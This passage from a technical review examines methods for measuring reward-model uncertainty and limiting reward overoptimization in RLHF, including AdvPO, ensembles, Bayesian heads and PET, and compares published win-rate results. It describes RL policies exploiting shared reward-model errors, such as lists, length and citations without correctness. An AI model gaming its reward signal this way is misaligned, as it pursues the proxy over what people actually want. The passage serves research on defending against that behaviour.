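The formal error bar requires a radius that contains the best head with a chosen probability. Zhang and colleagues instead choose a radius from their short list based on whether it stabilizes the width late in training and gives a high validation reward. The probability that this radius contains the best head is unknown, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply even if its proof had no gaps.

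### Trends over training and differences between responses

Width and error can both rise during training even if width doesn't predict which responses are wrong. Suppose the average width rises steadily from 1 to 3 over a run while the average error rises from 0 to 2, and that individual responses vary around each average independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The step averages are then almost perfectly correlated, but the step number would predict the average error just as well as the average width does. Across individual responses from the whole run, the correlation between width and error is about 0.57. Among responses from any single step it is zero, so penalizing the widest ones would remove good and bad responses alike.

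The trend can still help developers decide when to stop training or how strongly to restrain the policy. AdvPO needs more than this trend, but it doesn't need an accurate error estimate for every response. Its correction follows the average movement g, so it helps if the policy has moved in a direction where the head overestimates the reward. If the policy has moved in a poorly covered direction that improves its answers, the width grows in the same way and the correction holds back a good policy. To separate these cases, researchers would have to compare width and error among responses to the same prompt at the same training step, whereas Zhang and colleagues report the relationship over whole runs.

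Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to a response-level test. Their training method samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, A_j for response j, is its advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a linear head, the smallest change in the head's weights that flips the sign has length

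Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖e_j − ē‖,

where e_j is the response's embedding and ē is the group's average embedding. On TL;DR, responses with a larger Δ_j more often had the same advantage sign under the proxy and the gold model.

This shows that a reward model's own head and embedding can help identify unreliable scores. But Δ_j combines distance with the size of the advantage, and reward models are usually more reliable when the score gap is large, so the size of the advantage alone might explain much of the agreement. The distance is also Euclidean and uses no preference data, so it does not measure coverage. Ono and colleagues compared signs with the gold model on responses from the initial policy. At later checkpoints, they tested whether Δ_j predicted sensitivity to random changes in the reward model's weights, not whether it predicted reward error.

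### Does penalizing the width improve answers?

Zhang and colleagues ran a more practical test, with 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on human preferences and policies trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. If its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's percentage of wins, ties and losses.

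| Opponent | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same width, penalized response by response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of AdvPO's large win over PPO on TL;DR came from the reference responses. AdvPO without references lost to the full method by as wide a margin as PPO did. When PPO also used references, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. If AdvPO and PPO with references were equally good, a lead at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time on TL;DR and about 7 per cent of the time on HH.

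Zhang and colleagues show that including references adds a term that pulls the policy's average embedding towards that of the references. On TL;DR, the references were good summaries, so some of AdvPO's advantage may come from imitating good answers in embedding space, which would help even if the width predicted reward error poorly. Checkpoint selection also differed. For PPO they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, while for AdvPO they also avoided checkpoints where the width kept growing.

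The evidence for the width itself comes from a version that penalizes each response separately and uses no references. It beat PPO 33.5 per cent to 27 per cent on HH and 50 per cent to 30 per cent on TL;DR. With these sample sizes, only the TL;DR difference is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Ono and colleagues later tested AdvPO in six settings. They trained the proxies on labels from a larger gold model, which also judged the final answers. In the table, ordinary RL uses a KL penalty but no estimate of reward uncertainty, and the ensemble method subtracts a multiple of the variance among three smaller reward models. The table's figures are win rates against human-written reference responses on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm.

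| Task and model | Before RL | Ordinary RL | AdvPO | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 6.1% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 46.9% |

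AdvPO more than doubled the win rate on Pythia 1B but lowered it by almost 9 points on the smaller Qwen model. The standard deviations over three seeds on that Qwen model were 3.1 points for ordinary RL and 1.0 for AdvPO, so the drop is probably real. On AlpacaFarm, AdvPO prevented most of the damage that ordinary RL did, but the policies ended up only about as good as they were before training. Several other figures, including AdvPO's on the two larger TL;DR models, come from a single seed.

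Ono and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to responses with a small Δ_j and scored highest in five of the six settings. They argue that a penalty based on one worst-case head for the whole policy, as in AdvPO, cannot distinguish reliable responses from unreliable ones. This is slightly overstated, because the worst-case head lowers a response's score in proportion to how far its embedding lies along the penalized direction, so different responses receive different corrections. But the correction does not depend on whether a response's own ranking is fragile.

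### Reward models that share a pretraining run

The reward models in an ensemble can have different embeddings, so their disagreement can reveal errors that a width computed within one embedding leaves out. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this disagreement comes from pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

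The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about optimized responses. When one model picked the best of several samples, models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than models from other runs did. Given 16 samples, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore share some errors, even though each ends up with its own embedding.

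On TL;DR, answers chosen by best-of-N sampling with the largest single reward models beat the initial policy's answers 85.3 per cent of the time on average, as judged by a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this win rate to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90 per cent. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data also favoured the ensemble with different pretraining runs on TL;DR, but found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on helpfulness.

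These gains are only limited evidence for penalizing uncertainty, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that simply averaging the models' rewards usually worked about as well as penalizing disagreement. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, whether or not their disagreement shows which responses are bad.

The variance of a reward model's score over possible training runs has two parts:

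average variance within an embedding + variance between embeddings of the average score.

A width computed from one embedding estimates the first part of the error. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed captures some of the second part, and varying the pretraining seed captures more. An error that every model makes increases neither the width nor the ensemble's disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly point out that the methods of Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the pretrained representation.

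In the citation example, suppose that three of five reward models store only whether an answer cites a source, and the other two also store whether it is correct. The first three score a wrong, cited answer at 2, and the other two at about 1. The mean is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.05. A correct, cited answer scores 2 under all five models, so its score stays at 2 and it now ranks higher. The error bar within a model that stores only citations was about 0.06, far too small to have this effect.

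Eisenstein and colleagues also observed errors that every member shared, which no ensemble can reveal. Reinforcement learning exaggerated five patterns in the policies' outputs, whether the policies were trained against a single member or the whole ensemble. For the helpfulness task, about 8 per cent of answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50 per cent after training against the ensemble. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The policies had moved into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

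A width based on distance might have flagged some of these answers, because they differed visibly from the preference data, but only if the reward model's embedding represented the difference along a direction the comparisons covered poorly. Length, for instance, varied among the compared summaries, and the preferred ones were slightly longer, so the width could miss the problem, as in the earlier length example.

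### Bayesian versions of the last layer

Bayesian methods arrive at nearly the same width by treating the head as random. They start with a normal prior on its weights and approximate the distribution after seeing the preferences with another normal distribution, a step called the Laplace approximation. If z_i is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison i, the inverse covariance of the weights is

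H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)z_iz_i′ + λI,

where p_i is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The standard deviation of the score for an embedding e is √(e′H⁻¹e). Because H uses differences, it avoids the error in AdvPO's matrix of single embeddings, but it still takes the embedding itself as known.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with ensembles of small neural-network heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters and a method that randomly drops embedding coordinates. It omits the factors p_i(1 − p_i) for speed. Because these factors never exceed 1/4, omitting them at least halves the width in well-covered directions, though a tuned multiplier can correct for a uniform change of scale.

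The performance of the Bayesian head and the small-head ensembles depended heavily on the quality of the starting embedding. With general-purpose Qwen 3 backbones, they did worse than methods that also adapted the backbone. They improved substantially with backbones already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, and the Bayesian head then had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings. This second setup is close to the data split suggested earlier, provided that the new comparisons were not among the 26 million pairs.

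*RewardUQ* tested these methods on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, and deliberately left out policy optimization. Good average calibration on that benchmark can hide rare errors like those that best-of-1,000 sampling exploited in the earlier example.

Using more heads does not solve this either. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) varied the number of reward heads from 10 to 100 in a model that judges steps of reasoning about images. Average best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.05 to 56.57 per cent. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K samples as about √(2/(K−1)). For independent heads, that falls from 47 per cent with 10 heads to 14 per cent with 100. The much better variance estimate hardly improved accuracy, as would be expected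 if all the heads shared the remaining errors.

Hahami and colleagues also derive how large the penalty should be. If the reward for a response is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pessimistic reward is

μ − σ²/(2β),

where β is the KL coefficient. They note that the penalty is only as informative as the distribution behind it, and they report no experiments. Take the citation example with β = 0.25 and treat the unit width as σ. If the embedding stores only citations, σ is about 0.03 and the wrong, cited answer keeps a reward of 1.998. If the embedding also stores correctness, σ is 0.71 and the answer's reward falls from 1 to 0, while a correct, cited answer stays close to 2.

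Bayesian methods can also include some uncertainty about the backbone. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters and used the resulting uncertainty to reduce overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. To first order, this method uses the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights, so it resembles the full-gradient width that follows from the neural-tangent argument. But it starts from a single pretrained model, so it cannot show how much the scores would change with a different one.

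### Retraining the reward model against a policy

PET, the method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, makes the reward model itself pessimistic and computes no width. Developers first train an ordinary reward model, then fine-tune it to minimize

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + κ·L(r).

Here V_r(π) is the average score that reward model r gives to responses from policy π, L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data, and κ sets the importance of fitting that data. The policy π_r draws 64 responses and keeps the one that r scores highest. Each training step finds the responses that the current reward model scores highest, lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy, and penalizes any loss of accuracy on the human comparisons. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the final policy against it.

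The citation example shows why this can work without fixed features. The preference data fit a reward of 2 for citing a source exactly as well as a reward of 2 for being correct. On the hard question from earlier, the reference policy gives a cited answer 1.1 per cent of the time and a correct one 0.1 per cent of the time. A set of 64 samples therefore has a 51 per cent chance of including a cited answer but only a 6 per cent chance of including a correct one. The first two terms of PET's objective come to about 0.99 for the citation reward and 0.12 for the correctness reward. Since L(r) is the same for both, PET selects the correctness reward.

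For this to happen, the backbone must still be able to recover correctness, and training must find that solution instead of just shrinking the reward for citations. PET also uses no new labels, so it favours correctness here because that gives the policy less credit, and it would do the same even if people cared about citations. PET searches over what the whole network could represent instead of assuming a fixed embedding.

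The policy and the reward model were both Pythia models with one billion parameters. On TL;DR, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge, best-of-64 sampling beat human summaries 39.2 per cent of the time with the PET reward and 32.0 per cent with the ordinary reward. With 128 samples, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points (36.8 against 34.2 per cent). The table shows the results with PPO.

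| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PET prevented the collapse that occurred under the ordinary reward. Its best policy was only 0.6 points better than PPO with a KL penalty, so on this measure PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. The gain was larger on IMDB, where the task is to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The PET policy scored 98.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best competing method.

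The policy trained without a penalty produced text very far from the reference policy's, at a KL divergence of 114, yet performed as well as the best policy that stayed close. This distance was therefore a poor guide to quality once the reward model had changed. The experiment did not measure where the responses landed in either reward model's embedding, so it does not show whether a width computed from those embeddings would have flagged the ordinary policy's failures or wrongly penalized PET's successes.

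PET's guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true reward, as noted earlier, and that training finds the minimum of the objective. It compares the resulting policy with any best-of-N policy that the preference data cover, with coverage measured by a coefficient like that of Zhan and colleagues. The guarantee applies to best-of-N policies, but the result without a KL penalty came from PPO. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from its base policy, so PPO optimized the PET reward on responses far from those used to make it pessimistic.
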